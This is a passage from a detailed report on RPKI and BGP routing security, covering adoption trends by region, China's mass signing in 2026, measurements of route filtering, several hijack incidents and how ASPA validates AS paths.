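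Cooper and colleagues described a takedown that was possible, not one that had happened. CSRIC (2012), an advisory group to the US communications regulator, argued that any assessment should also count the risks of leaving BGP as it was. Hijacks and leaks were already causing outages, whereas the threat from registries was mainly hypothetical. This favours RPKI but does not remove the objection. *SoK* (2024), a review of RPKI security, still warns that local authorities can legally compel a registry to block addresses. Distribution is also highly concentrated. Müller-Brus and colleagues found that the five registries' servers distributed 91% of the individual authorizations in ROAs in December 2025.

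### A registry in court

A registry may also become unable to act, as AFRINIC's troubles suggest. According to *AFRINIC Crisis*, a statement by ISPA, South Africa's association of internet providers, AFRINIC had lacked a functioning board and chief executive since 2023, when a court in Mauritius placed it in receivership. BTW Media, which often presents the side of Cloud Innovation, AFRINIC's opponent, traces much of the conflict to that company's commercial use of millions of African IPv4 addresses. A court froze up to $50 million of AFRINIC's money in 2021. An election in June 2025 was annulled, and although AFRINIC later regained a board, litigation continued into 2026.

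Several observers connect the crisis to RPKI. APC, an international network of civil society groups, lists RPKI among AFRINIC's services. In *ICANN fosters some not so smart ideas for AFRINIC* (2025), the Internet Governance Project asks how well the registry could run RPKI under a proposed council chosen by a board dominated by African heads of state.

BTW Media's *AFRINIC's customers were the continuity backstop* explains that networks kept exchanging routes because most operational decisions do not involve the registry. Changing a ROA does involve it. If a registry stops processing changes, a holder that moves its addresses to a new AS is left with an old ROA that makes its new route invalid, while a holder that never signed can move freely. AFRINIC's members cannot take their addresses to another registry, so doubts about its future give them a reason not to sign. It is unclear whether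 this has contributed to Africa's low coverage, because the coverage figures do not show why holders stayed out.

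## What made adoption speed up after 2018?

In January 2019, about 12% of IPv4 prefixes had a ROA. By 1 May 2024, more than half of the IPv4 routes in the global table had one (Madory, *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*, 2024). According to IPinfo, the valid share of all routed prefixes rose from 54.0% in September 2025 to 70.3% in September 2026. It had risen by only three to four points in each of the two previous years.

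Growth was nearly linear for the four years up to the 2024 milestone. In 2023, Madory, an analyst at the monitoring company Kentik, and Job Snijders used this trend to predict that most routes would have ROAs in about May 2024, and they reached that point on May 1. Such steady growth makes it unlikely that any single decision in those years caused a surge. The causes probably acted gradually, or many small ones came in close succession.

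### Prefixes, addresses and traffic

Coverage figures differ partly because researchers count different things. Suppose the internet had three address holders. A announces one /16, B announces ten separate /24s, and C announces one /20. C runs a video service that receives 80% of all traffic, and A and B receive 10% each.

| Who signs | Share of prefixes | Share of addresses | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
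| Only A | 8% | 91% | 10% |
| Only B | 83% | 4% | 10% |
| Only C | 8% | 6% | 80% |

On the real internet, ROAs covered a much larger share of traffic than of routes. In 2024, when half of IPv4 routes had ROAs, 70.3% of the traffic in Kentik's data went to valid routes. (IPinfo's prefix figure for 2026 matches this only by coincidence.) Madory attributes the gap to large content companies and consumer internet providers, which signed their routes early and account for a disproportionate share of traffic.

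Counts of addresses give most weight to holders of large blocks, including the big Chinese carriers. IPinfo measured the share of IPv4 addresses in valid routes each September:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 42.7% | 47.9% | 53.1% | 65.0% |
| China | – | – | 3.7% | 83.0% |
| World without China | – | – | 58.0% | 63.2% |

Outside China, coverage rose by 5.2 points in the last year, slightly less than in the year before. The acceleration in 2026 therefore came largely from China, although coverage also rose quickly in countries such as Egypt (from 23% to 99%), Kazakhstan (16% to 84%) and Mexico (37% to 78%).

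The number of ROAs is a poor measure of progress. It grew by 23% in 2025, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026), but the number of distinct IPv4 addresses covered grew by only 10%.

### Signing without checking

These figures don't show how many networks check routes. *Asia Pacific RPKI Update* (Hermoso, 2026), a presentation for APNIC, shows that adoption differs greatly between signing routes and checking them. The last column below gives the share of APNIC Labs' measurement points where invalid routes were dropped.

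| Registry region, February 2026 | Valid IPv4 routes | Change in a year | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIPE NCC | 74.1% | +2 points | 35.3% |
| LACNIC | 66.6% | +5 points | 13.9% |
| AFRINIC | 56.6% | +18 points | 27.4% |
| APNIC | 55.5% | +3 points | 13.2% |
| ARIN | 52.5% | +10 points | 61.3% |
| World | 60.3% | +6 points | 26.6% |

ARIN's region had the lowest share of signed routes and by far the highest rate of checking. Africa gained the most signed routes while its registry was still in litigation, so the litigation evidently did not stop many address holders from signing.

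The contrast is even greater within South East Asia. Thailand had valid ROAs for 88.1% of its IPv4 routes but a checking rate of only 0.3%, while Myanmar's figures were 91.8% and 65.3%. In *Routing security in APAC*, Hermoso (2026) notes that a country's checking rate can rise quickly once a few major transit operators start filtering. Address holders in Thailand did not wait for their own country's networks to check routes, and they didn't need to, because large foreign carriers were already dropping false routes to their addresses.

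### Which causes have the best evidence?

A ROA does not record why its holder signed it, so the evidence for most causes is timing and comparisons. The table lists the main candidates, ranked from strongest evidence to weakest.

| Accelerator | Evidence that it increased signing | Evidence that it increased checking |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk signing for a few large carriers (China, 2026) | Direct, but the reason for the decision is undocumented | None |
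| Easy signing combined with personal contact (Indonesia, 2021) | Strong | None |
| Large carriers dropping invalid routes | Plausible | Direct for the carriers, plausible for others |
| Exchanges dropping invalid routes | Weak | Direct for routes the exchange distributes |
| Correction of faulty records | None | Plausible |
| Government plans and proposals | Weak | Weak |
| Cloud companies' peering conditions, MANRS and public shaming | Weak | Weak |

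### Easy signing in Indonesia

Holders in Indonesia get their addresses from a national registry, IDNIC, which operates under APNIC and has more than 5,100 members. IDNIC built its signing system in 2019 and let members create ROAs through its web portal in 2020. That November, valid ROAs still covered only 1% of Indonesian routes, according to *Securing The Indonesia Routing Table* (Lumintarjo, 2026), a presentation by IDNIC's chairman. IDNIC began an awareness campaign in 2021, and coverage reached 43% that June and 64% in August.

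The campaign used workshops, social media and direct approaches to members. Lumintarjo credits these three channels with 3,918 ROAs, of which 3,641 apparently came from the direct approaches. IDNIC also emailed members to warn them that their announcements were not secure. A button in the portal let them fix an unsigned or invalid route, and a badge on IDNIC's website showed visitors whether the address they were using had a ROA.

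This is the best evidence that contacting holders matters, because the portal was open before the rise and hardly anyone had used it. It also fits the results of the North American campaign to contact legacy holders. But IDNIC changed several things within a short time, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the rise came from the emails and how much from the button. Easy signing also doesn't explain why some regions with good portals still lag.

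APNIC (2026) describes the whole change as a rise from under 1% in 2021 to over 90% in 2026, and emphasizes a different cause. It calls the Indonesia Internet Exchange's (IIX) decision to drop invalid routes a major "forcing function". An internet exchange is a facility where many networks connect to swap traffic. IIX connects 791 networks, and its route servers pass each network's announcements to the others, so one filter on those servers protects every member that uses them. MANRS's *Routing Security SIG at APRICOT 2026, Jakarta, Indonesia* (2026) likewise credits coordination between the registry and the exchange.

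The dates don't suggest that dropping invalid routes had a large effect on signing. According to Lumintarjo's slides, the exchange has dropped them since 2023, when coverage had already reached 75%. APNIC's account implies that the policy began when coverage was 89% to 90%, which IDNIC's own series didn't reach until after February 2025. At least five sixths of the increase came before the policy if it began in 2023, and nearly all of it did if the later date is right.

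The exchange's rule also puts no direct pressure on holders who have not signed, because IIX drops invalid routes but still accepts unsigned ones. The rule does force members with faulty ROAs to correct them. It may also have encouraged some holders to sign in anticipation of a stricter rule, since IIX accepts unsigned routes "for now", according to the slides.

The size of Indonesia's late growth in signing depends on the measure. APNIC's *Securing Indonesia's Internet* (2025) reports a rise from 66.03% to 90.55% in three months of 2025, while IDNIC's series rises by only four points in the year to February 2026. The gap could arise if APNIC's figure counts addresses, IDNIC's counts routes, and a few holders of very large address blocks signed late. Checking stayed at about 22% throughout the surge in APNIC's figures, so more signing did not quickly lead to more checking.

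### The large carriers

Large carriers are the main gatekeepers in routing. AT&T was dropping invalid routes from its peers by February 2019, and NTT followed in March 2020. The largest carriers reach the whole internet without buying service from anyone, and by 2022 all but two of them were dropping invalid routes.

Zayo, one of the two holdouts, shows how much easier rejecting invalid routes became for late adopters. In 2022 it announced that it had begun dropping invalid routes from its peers, which made little difference because nearly all its big peers were already refusing to carry them. Dropping invalid routes from customers, who pay for their routes to be carried, was riskier, and Zayo waited until April 2024 to do it. Madory dated the change by tracking routes that researchers announce with deliberately conflicting ROAs. Zayo stopped carrying one of these at 16:24 UTC on 1 April,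 and the parts of its network that still carried others stopped on 12 April. The only one of the largest carriers still accepting invalid routes was then Sparkle, an Italian carrier, which began rejecting them in February 2026.

These tests show that the carriers changed which routes the rest of the internet receives. From January 2022 to April 2024, the average number of RouteViews measurement points that received an invalid route fell by 24%.

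The effect on signing is harder to establish. AT&T's decision came near the start of the long rise, as the threshold model predicts. But coverage did not grow noticeably faster after most of the other large carriers joined, or after Zayo completed its change. The carriers' filtering probably gave holders a reason to sign, but given the wide regional differences, local registries and costs probably determined when they did.

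### Fewer faulty records?

Fewer faulty ROAs would make checking safer, but the trend is mixed. Madory counted 4,978 invalid IPv4 routes at the start of 2022 and 4,211 in April 2024, even though the number of signed routes had grown considerably. But he counted only routes visible from at least ten measurement points. Fewer invalid routes meet that threshold as more networks drop them, so part of the apparent improvement may be due to filtering.

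Hermoso found that the worldwide number of invalid IPv4 routes rose in the year to February 2026, while invalid IPv6 routes fell from about 12,000 to 8,000. In 2025 most invalid IPv4 routes were for smaller blocks than the ROA allowed, but a year later most had the wrong origin AS. Address holders seem to have learned to set the maximum length correctly, but not always to update their ROAs when the announcing network changes.

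Some faults persist because they do little harm. IPinfo found 34 routes that the Italian operator WIND TRE announces in conflict with its own ROAs. Nineteen are for blocks smaller than the ROAs permit, and fifteen come from one WIND TRE network although the ROA names another. Few other networks accept these routes, but WIND TRE also announces valid routes for the larger blocks around them, so its customers can stay online even if nobody fixes the records.

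Exchanges and carriers can also reduce the risk by waiting for more networks to sign their routes. Once a provider's customers sign too, the provider's ROA makes fewer of their routes invalid. This partly supports Lumintarjo's argument that an invalid result is reliable at 89% coverage because it no longer reflects missing data. But high coverage does not prevent typing errors or outdated AS numbers.

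### Cloud companies, norms and public pressure

Cloud and content companies influence other networks because a provider that connects to them directly doesn't have to pay a carrier for that traffic. They can drop invalid routes, as Google and Amazon do, or require valid ROAs before connecting. Google and Amazon began checking routes shortly before ROAs increased in 2022, but several large carriers had also begun by then, and routing data cannot show which networks signed to satisfy a cloud company. The companies' own ROAs had a more measurable effect. They help explain why ROAs covered a much larger share of traffic than of routes.

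Members of MANRS, the voluntary code of routing practice, promise to filter false routes, keep their contact details current and publish their routing information. They can publish that information in the older routing databases, so a network can join without signing any ROAs. Five years after China Telecom joined, ROA coverage in China was still close to zero.

Verisign, which runs the .com and .net domains, was another early member of MANRS. It joined in 2017, but *Verisign's Path to RPKI*, by Hollyman and Siddique, describes it as still at an early stage of RPKI adoption in 2023. One reason was a circular dependency. Validators use domain names to find the repositories that hold ROAs, and all five regional registries use .net names for theirs. If a fault in RPKI cut off Verisign's servers, it could also disrupt the system needed to repair the fault. Verisign therefore required monitoring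 and automated record-keeping before it would test further. Hollyman and Siddique support MANRS, but their account suggests that membership alone did not overcome these concerns.

In April 2020, Cloudflare opened *Is BGP Safe Yet?*, a website that uses public shaming to push internet providers to drop invalid routes. Visitors can test their own provider, and the site lists large operators as safe or unsafe. AT&T and NTT had already begun filtering before it opened, so the site cannot explain their decisions. It may have helped persuade later adopters, but Zayo did not finish introducing filtering until four years after the launch, when almost all of its competitors were already doing it. Competitive pressure or lower risk would explain Zayo's timing equally well.

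### Governments

The United States has mostly encouraged adoption without requiring it. In September 2024, the White House cyber office published a roadmap for secure routing, as instructed in a 2023 national cybersecurity plan. The roadmap recommends RPKI but does not oblige private networks to use it.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) came closer to regulation in June 2024. Its proposal, *Reporting on Border Gateway Protocol Risk Mitigation Progress; Secure Internet Routing* (2024), would require consumer broadband providers to write plans for signing and checking routes and update them every year. Nine large providers, including AT&T, Comcast and Verizon, would have to file their plans with the FCC and report data every quarter. Under a draft the FCC (2024) released in May, a large provider could stop filing new plans once it had ROAs for at least 90% of the routes whose addresses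 it controlled. The proposal sets no industry-wide deadline for signing or checking.

The FCC pointed out that the federal government was far behind. Valid ROAs covered less than 1% of the traffic originating from federal networks, compared with 36% of the traffic from other US networks.

The proposal has not become a rule. The FCC's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026), released in August, still lists it under "Long-Term Actions". The proposal relied mainly on the FCC's authority over broadband under Title II of the Communications Act, and a federal appeals court rejected the Title II classification of broadband in January 2025. The telecom security ruling that the FCC rescinded in November 2025 was part of a separate proceeding.

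Signing in ARIN's region rose by about ten percentage points in the year to February 2026, so the roadmap and the threat of regulation may have had some effect. But ARIN had also eased its contracts, and no comparison separates the effects of the three. Neither the roadmap nor the threat of regulation explains much of the high rate of checking in North America, because most of the largest carriers were filtering before 2024.

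European rules are somewhat firmer but cover only certain organizations. The Dutch government set a deadline of the end of 2024 for using RPKI on its own networks. A European Union regulation of October 2024 requires cloud companies, data centres and some other digital businesses to follow best practices in routing security. Signing in the RIPE NCC region, which includes the EU, rose by only about two points in the year to February 2026, but the region already had the highest coverage, so it had less left to gain.

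### China in 2026

China's increase was much faster than any the gradual causes had produced. At the end of December 2025, only 2.9% of its routed prefixes were valid. The national registry, CNNIC, was publishing 2,336 validated records on 1 April 2026, and Kentik counted 95,535 by 20 July. That increase equalled about 12% of the world total at the end of 2025. By September, China had contributed almost 60% of the year's global gain, measured by addresses.

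Ten networks received about half of the additional records. Nine belong to the three state-owned carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, and the tenth is Tencent's cloud network. China Mobile's main network went from 100 records to 20,761, nearly all of them in a single ROA that had contained 69 records in April. The change also reached beyond the biggest networks, as CNNIC's records listed 806 AS numbers, up from 290.

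Preparations had been visible since 2025, when CNNIC trained more than 400 people, ran a test across several networks and held an RPKI forum in October, according to *CNNIC UPDATE* (Yu, 2026). CNNIC also published an *RPKI Deployment Guide* (2025), written with China Mobile and the research institutes of China Telecom and China Unicom. The guide tells address holders to sign for core networks and critical services before the rest. It recommends that networks that check routes first observe the results without dropping anything, then filter selected routes, and finally reject every invalid route.

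The guide also gives the most detailed statement of motives. It describes routing security in terms of network sovereignty and the protection of critical infrastructure, and warns that hijacks could disrupt government, finance and energy. It predicts that other networks may become less willing to carry routes from networks without RPKI, which may even become marginalized. If the carriers shared this concern, foreign filtering and peering conditions influenced China's decision. But the guide contains no order to sign and no deadline, and its promotion of RPKI does not prove why the carriers acted six months later.

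Other Chinese documents do not identify a cause either. 推进IPv6规模部署和应用专家委员会's *中国IPv6发展报告* (2026), a national IPv6 progress report from July, sets a target for detecting BGP anomalies but does not mention RPKI. Tang's *Driving High-quality Development of Internet Fundamental Resources* (2026) describes a guideline from four government departments that lists RPKI among the technologies in which China should overcome technical bottlenecks. Tang's report appeared in August, after most of the signing, and mentions no requirement to create ROAs. In May, APNIC (2026) agreed with a national exchange in Hangzhou to provide training and set up a local copy of its RPKI repository, but bulk signing had already begun, so the agreement cannot have started it.

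No public document explains who decided on the mass signing or why it began in April. The speed of the signing and the concentration of records in the state carriers suggest a coordinated decision. Coordination is much easier when three companies hold most of a country's addresses than when thousands of holders have to act separately, but it does not happen automatically. South Korea also has a national registry and a highly developed internet, yet Kentik reports that its coverage remained close to zero.

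Foreign carriers that drop invalid routes can now protect most Chinese addresses from false origin claims. The new ROAs do not show whether Chinese networks check the routes they receive. When APNIC signed the agreement in May, it still described wider checking by Chinese operators as a goal, which it planned to encourage through the local repository and training.

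## How much does a partly deployed system protect?

A ROA protects a prefix only where other networks act on it, and nobody has a complete list of the networks that do. Operators seldom publish their routing policies, so researchers have to infer from outside which networks are protected. This is hard because a network that never uses an invalid route may be dropping such routes or may never receive them.

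### Which networks drop invalid routes?

RoVista, a measurement project by researchers at Virginia Tech and elsewhere, tests whether a network can reach a server to which only invalid routes lead. The researchers don't need to control a computer inside the network. They look for an ordinary host there that numbers its outgoing packets from a single counter, and then proceed as follows:

1. They send the server a connection request that gives the host's address as the sender, so the server replies to the host.
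2. The host never asked for a connection, so it answers with a reset.
3. If the host's network has a route to the server, the reset arrives and the exchange ends. If the network has no such route, the reset never arrives, the server repeats its reply and the host sends another reset.
4. They probe the host before and after, and the change in its counter reveals how many resets it sent.

The spread of filtering has made this test harder to run. The researchers once had 40 to 50 suitable invalid prefixes and now have about five. The test also cannot distinguish a network that filters routes itself from one that buys service from a provider that does.

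Chung's *RoVista+* describes a successor that addresses both problems. The team announces its own prefix and runs the repository that holds its ROAs, so it can send one validator a ROA that conflicts with the announcement and send the others a correct one. Networks that rely on the first validator and drop invalid routes then can't reach the team's server.

Timing helps distinguish networks that filter independently from customers of a provider that filters. Routers fetch new data on their own schedules, by default every ten minutes, so networks that filter independently usually lose contact at different times, while customers of the same filtering provider lose it together. In Comcast's case, 94 networks lost contact simultaneously.

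Of the 21,827 networks measured, 2,942 (13%) were protected, but only 1,127 (5%) filtered routes themselves. Providers protected the other 1,815. These figures may understate the protection against a real hijack, because a network with two providers can still reach the test server if only one provider's validator received the conflicting ROA. An ordinary ROA reaches every validator.

Chung also found that a changed ROA took 60 to 120 minutes to affect routes. Most major incidents since 1997 ended within about two hours, so a holder who signs only after a hijack begins will usually be too late.

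The protection looks stronger when measured by how far routes spread. On 28 September 2026, IPinfo found that a typical valid prefix was visible from 596 of the routers that feed public monitoring projects, an unsigned prefix from 595 and an invalid one from only two. Signing a route therefore did not make it spread further, but a conflict with a ROA nearly always stopped it from spreading. Spain had the highest share of invalid IPv4 prefixes of any country, at 28.2%, but the share was 0.057% when counted by addresses and weighted by how many routers saw each route.

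Filtering may not account for the whole gap between 596 and two. Some invalid routes arise when an operator announces part of a larger address block to only a few neighbours, and these might not have travelled far even without RPKI.

### How other networks' choices matter

A carrier's filtering also protects the networks behind it, so a few large networks can keep most invalid routes from spreading. If a hijacker's only provider drops the false route, no other network needs to check it.

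The same dependence can also defeat a network's own check. Suppose AS64501 announces 10.20.5.0/24, a block inside AS64500's signed 10.20.0.0/16. AS64505 drops the false /24, but its provider AS64504 does not check routes:

1. AS64505 has no route to the /24, so it uses the valid route to the /16 and sends a packet for 10.20.5.9 to AS64504.
2. AS64504 has both routes and follows the more specific one.
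3. The packet reaches the hijacker, although AS64505 rejected the hijacker's route.

Researchers call this collateral damage. The damage doesn't show up in AS64505's routing table, and AS64505 can avoid it only by sending the traffic through another network.

*TORCH* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured where IPv6 traffic actually goes. The researchers sent probes through devices that unpack IPv6 packets from inside IPv4 ones and forward them, which let them observe traffic as if it had started in other people's networks. Each day they used an average of 5,316 of these devices and targeted about 216 prefixes that had invalid routes.

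For each probe, they identified the last network that responded, then looked for that network in public routing data. They counted the traffic as reaching the invalid origin if that network lay on a path to the invalid origin but not on a path to a valid one. A network's score is the share of tested prefixes for which its traffic could not reach an invalid origin.

In December 2025, 26.9% of 1,685 networks scored above 90%, while 30.4% scored below 50%. The 17 largest carriers varied just as widely, with eight scoring above 90%. Deutsche Telekom scored 99.1%, and AT&T and Verizon 98.7%, but Arelion (formerly Telia Carrier) scored 50.0% and Level 3 only 40.2%. Sparkle scored 59.6% and began rejecting invalid routes two months later.

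These scores are hard to reconcile with evidence that nearly all the largest carriers had begun filtering by 2024. RoVista had rated 16 of the same 17 carriers as well protected in IPv4. Tian and colleagues think RoVista used too few test prefixes and so overestimated filtering. Carriers may also treat IPv6 differently from IPv4 or make exceptions for paying customers. Because the score depends on where packets go, a carrier that rejects every invalid route can still score lower when a neighbour forwards its packets to the wrong place.

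Tian and colleagues found such a case at the core of the internet. Two networks, probably run by the same organization, were announcing the same IPv6 prefix, but only one was authorized to do so. The carrier Tata held routes to both. The researchers could measure traffic from 15 other large carriers, and all of it ended up at the unauthorized network, although 14 of the carriers appeared to have only the valid route. An Arelion router in New York had selected the valid route, but packets sent from it still followed the invalid one. The researchers identified 845 affected networks downstream of these carriers. The conflict was harmless, but a hijacker could have benefited from the same arrangement.

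The protection a ROA gives depends heavily on how well connected the hijacker is. In another test, more than 84% of networks could reach a prefix that Cloudflare deliberately announces with an invalid route, whereas IPinfo found that a typical invalid route is visible from two routers. Cloudflare announces its test prefix from hundreds of locations, so many networks can receive it without relying on a carrier that filters. A hijacker with one or two providers is much easier to isolate.

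### False routes that passed the check

Even universal checking would not have stopped the hijack of Softaculous, a company that makes software for web hosting firms. According to Kentik's *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor*, a false route appeared on 28 August 2026 for 162.55.80.0/24, the address block containing Softaculous's update servers. The block was part of a /16 belonging to Hetzner, a German hosting company whose network is AS24940.

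The false path ended in "62390, 24940", as if Hetzner had announced the block to a company called NexonHost. Hetzner's ROA named AS24940 as the origin and allowed any block size from /16 to /24.

| Test | False route | Result with Hetzner's ROA | Result with a maximum length of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the block inside the ROA's prefix? | yes | pass | pass |
| Is the origin AS24940? | yes, but forged | pass | pass |
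| Is a /24 small enough to exceed the limit? | /24 | no, so valid | yes, so invalid |

Hetzner was not announcing a /24 for this block, so no legitimate route of the same size competed with the false one. Kentik thinks it probably came from NexonHost's network, either because someone broke in or because a customer exploited weak security. The attacker obtained a genuine certificate for Softaculous's domains and delivered a malicious update to what Softaculous called a small number of installations.

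The IETF warns of this kind of attack in its advice on maximum lengths. A strict ROA would have left the attacker only a forged route to the whole /16, which some networks might still have accepted. As in the KlaySwap theft, the company under attack did not hold the addresses, so it could not have changed the ROA itself.

BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) uses public routing archives to reconstruct a longer campaign that used false origins first and then false paths. Between 10 June and 7 July, two networks, AS402425 and AS198474, announced 13 /24 blocks inside the address space of China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom, giving their own numbers as the origin. None of the blocks had a ROA at the time, so routers classed the false routes as "not found" and accepted them. The median announcement lasted 5.5 minutes. By November, ROAs had made 12 of the 13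 routes invalid.

From 19 July the false routes ended in the carriers' real AS numbers, with AS402425 inserted directly before them in the path. One path contained "402425, 4837", which made AS402425 appear to be a neighbour of China Unicom's AS4837. Origin validation could not catch this, because AS4837 was the correct origin. The first six prefixes covered about 1.44 million addresses, and a single snapshot on 1 August contained 1,294 China Mobile prefixes. The number later settled at 76 a day, and the routes disappeared after 14 October.

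BGPKIT first searched only for false origins and concluded that the campaign had ended on 7 July. Searching whole paths revealed the later activity. The attackers changed their method during the same months as China's mass signing, but the archives do not show why. The archives also record routes rather than diverted traffic, so the number of prefixes does not measure the damage.

### How ASPA checks a path

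Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) is designed to catch many such paths without requiring every network to take part. The draft *A Profile for Autonomous System Provider Authorization* (Snijders, Azimov and colleagues, 2026) defines an object that contains one AS number and a list of its upstream providers. The holder of the AS number signs the object, and validators download it along with ROAs.

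The check relies on the usual commercial pattern, in which a route climbs from customer to provider, crosses at most one link between peers, and then descends from provider to customer. If a route descends to a customer and then climbs again, that customer has leaked it.

Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues (2026), in *BGP AS_PATH Verification Based on Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) Objects*, turn this pattern into a test. For two neighbouring networks x and y on a path, there are three possible results:

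- *Provider*: x has signed a list that includes y.
- *Not provider*: x has signed a list that omits y.
- *No attestation*: x has signed nothing.

The networks on the path run from the origin, AS(1), to the neighbour that delivered the route, AS(N). Let U be the furthest position the route could have climbed to, which is that of the first network whose next step is "not provider", or N if there is no such step. Let u be the furthest position the route provably climbed to, which is found the same way except that a "no attestation" step also ends the climb.

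A route that arrives from a customer or peer should have climbed at every hop, so it is invalid if U < N, unknown if U = N but u < N, and valid if u = N.

Suppose AS64500 has signed a list naming AS64502 as its only provider. AS64504 checks routes from two customers, AS64502 and the hijacker AS64501.

| Path received by AS64504 | Has AS64502 signed? | U | u | N | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
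| 64502, 64500 | either | 2 | 2 | 2 | valid |
| 64501, 64500 | either | 1 | 1 | 2 | invalid |
| 64501, 64502, 64500 | no | 3 | 2 | 3 | unknown |
| 64501, 64502, 64500 | yes, without naming AS64501 | 2 | 2 | 3 | invalid |

The second path is a forgery of the kind used against Softaculous. To stop it, only AS64500 has to sign and only AS64504 has to check. With BGPsec, a single non-participating network between them would have removed the protection. ASPA's signed lists do not travel with the route, so a network in the middle cannot strip them out.

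In the third path, the hijacker inserts AS64502 to make the route look plausible. The forgery works only if AS64502 has signed nothing, and the extra hop makes the route less attractive. If AS64501 were a careless customer of both AS64502 and AS64504 instead of a hijacker, it could accidentally leak a route with the same path. Once AS64502 signs, AS64504 can reject both the forgery and the leak.

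Routes from a provider may also descend, so the test measures the descent in the same way from the other end. If D is the furthest the route could have descended, the path is invalid when U + D < N. A network can detect a leak even if an earlier network accepted it without checking. In an example from APNIC (2026), a provider passes such a leak to a customer, which can still detect it if the networks on either side of the leaker have signed.

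The rule also misses some forged paths. U and D are each at least 1, so a two-network path received from a provider can never be invalid. A provider can therefore falsely claim a direct link to the origin, and its customers will not detect the forgery with ASPA. A forged path can also place two networks that have signed nothing next to each other without that link making the path invalid. Azimov and colleagues recommend rejecting invalid paths and giving unknown ones the same preference as valid ones. Operators made the same compromise with unsigned prefixes.

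Both forged paths from 2026 would have failed this test at a network that received them from a customer or peer, if Hetzner and China Unicom had signed accurate lists. Neither NexonHost nor AS402425 would have needed to cooperate.

### Who uses ASPA?

The number of networks with a signed provider list grew from 87 at the end of 2024 to 556 a year later, according to Job Snijders's review of 2025. *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them* (Zhang, 2026) counts 4,136 by 16 November 2026, which is about 5% of the networks in the routing table. The growth came after RIPE NCC, ARIN and APNIC opened signing services, and all five registries are expected to offer them by the end of 2026.

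Some signatures protect far more routes than others. Zhang examined 70 networks that had signed a statement that they have no providers. Eight belonged to large carriers, including Cogent, Arelion and AT&T. Seven of these eight each appeared in paths to at least 78% of all prefixes, so their statements can expose many leaks in which a small customer appears to be a large carrier's provider. Of the 70 networks, 53 did not appear in any path.

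Nine of the 15 networks that signers most often name as providers have not signed their own lists. Of those nine, Hurricane Electric is named most often, by 621 networks. For these customers, the first step of the path is protected but the next is not, as in the third row of the table above.

Checking is much rarer than signing. APNIC reported in July that open-source routing software supported ASPA and several commercial manufacturers had released or were developing support, but few networks were validating paths. The standard was also unfinished. In July, *Coordinating ASPA Publication* (Snijders, 2026) listed three documents in the working group's last call. By August, the draft on path checking had reached consensus in the group and was waiting for its formal write-up. Thousands of networks had signed before the rules for checking were final, much as some European holders had signed ROAs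 in 2011.

### When the security system causes the failure

On 3 January 2024, an intruder logged in to Orange España's account at RIPE NCC. Malware had stolen the password, which was "ripeadmin", and the account did not require a second login step. The intruder altered the company's ROAs so they conflicted with its real announcements. Other networks then dropped Orange España's genuine routes, and many of its customers lost service for part of the day.

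The signatures were correct, and the networks that dropped the routes were following the rules. The intruder did not have to forge a route or break any cryptography. A few years earlier, the same intrusion would have done little damage, because hardly any carriers checked routes.

Losing records usually does less harm than publishing false ones, because most of the affected routes just become unsigned. According to APNIC's *RPKI availability concern* (2025), the loss would not take effect everywhere at once if the registry's repository became unreachable. The records APNIC manages directly are normally valid for at least five days, so validators already running could use their stored copies for a while, but one installed during the outage would have none.

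Smaller faults of this kind are common. Connections to repositories time out, servers are misconfigured, and some publish malformed files, so ROAs temporarily disappear from the data that routers receive. In 2024, security researchers also reported 18 vulnerabilities in the popular validators, including some that let a hostile repository crash a validator or corrupt its results. Chung found that 52% of the networks whose validators the project could identify relied on a single validator, although the IETF recommends several. Only 14% used validators in more than one network.

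Another worry was that RPKI would make routing less stable, because every change to a ROA can cause routers to switch routes and notify their neighbours. Samuele Quinzi, Cristel Pelsser and Giuseppe Di Battista tested this with more than 11 years of data. Domain Brief's *RPKI verursacht weniger als ein Prozent der BGP-Updates* (2026) reports that the share of IPv4 routing updates linked to RPKI rose from 0.069% in May 2024 to 0.116% in August 2025. The researchers counted every update to an affected prefix within three hours of a change in RPKI, so the true share is probably lower. Quinzi attributes the increase to the growth of RPKI and considers the effect on stability negligible.

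### Good enough or immature?

Critics who consider RPKI immature can point to the fragile validators, unreliable repositories and weak account security described above. Operators also have little experience of running the system strictly, since they still accept unsigned routes and keep routing traffic when records go missing.

Schulmann and colleagues summed up the case for using RPKI anyway as "deployed is better than perfect". An unreliable validator seldom leaves a network worse off than no validator, since missing data mostly returns routes to their pre-RPKI state. The argument is weaker for false records, because Orange España would have stayed online if nobody had been able to sign a ROA for its addresses or if nobody had been checking routes against ROAs.

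Operators disagree along similar lines. In his review of 2025, Snijders judged that RPKI was working well, provided its managers kept improving how they package and deliver its data. Another engineer replied on the NANOG list that RPKI does nothing to stop attackers and prevents only some configuration mistakes.

The hijacks of 2026 show that this reply goes too far. A strict ROA would have made the Softaculous route invalid, and ROAs for the 13 Chinese blocks would have done the same to the first wave of false routes there. But the engineer was right that a determined attacker can adapt, as happened within two weeks in the second wave. RPKI already protects well enough against accidents and crude hijacks to justify the effort of signing and checking. But a company cannot yet treat a valid route as proof that its traffic will reach the right place, so a bank or software distributor still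 needs separate protection for what it sends.

Networks can fix some of the remaining weaknesses without waiting for others to act. Holders can remove loose maximum lengths and protect their registry accounts with a second login step. Operators that check routes can run several independent validators. Collateral damage and forged paths are harder to fix, because the networks that would have to filter or sign are often not the ones that suffer.

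## Did other internet identity systems spread in the same way?

RPKI's history is only one case, so it supports a forecast weakly. Four other systems also let one party prove something to strangers: web encryption, signed domain names, email authentication and signed caller IDs. Only web encryption has become nearly universal, and that took about 25 years.

### Web encryption

A website that offers encrypted connections (HTTPS) presents a certificate in which a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to the site's name. Browsers have checked these certificates since the mid-1990s, so a site that obtained one could protect its visitors at once. In the threshold model, nearly all the checkers were in place from the start.

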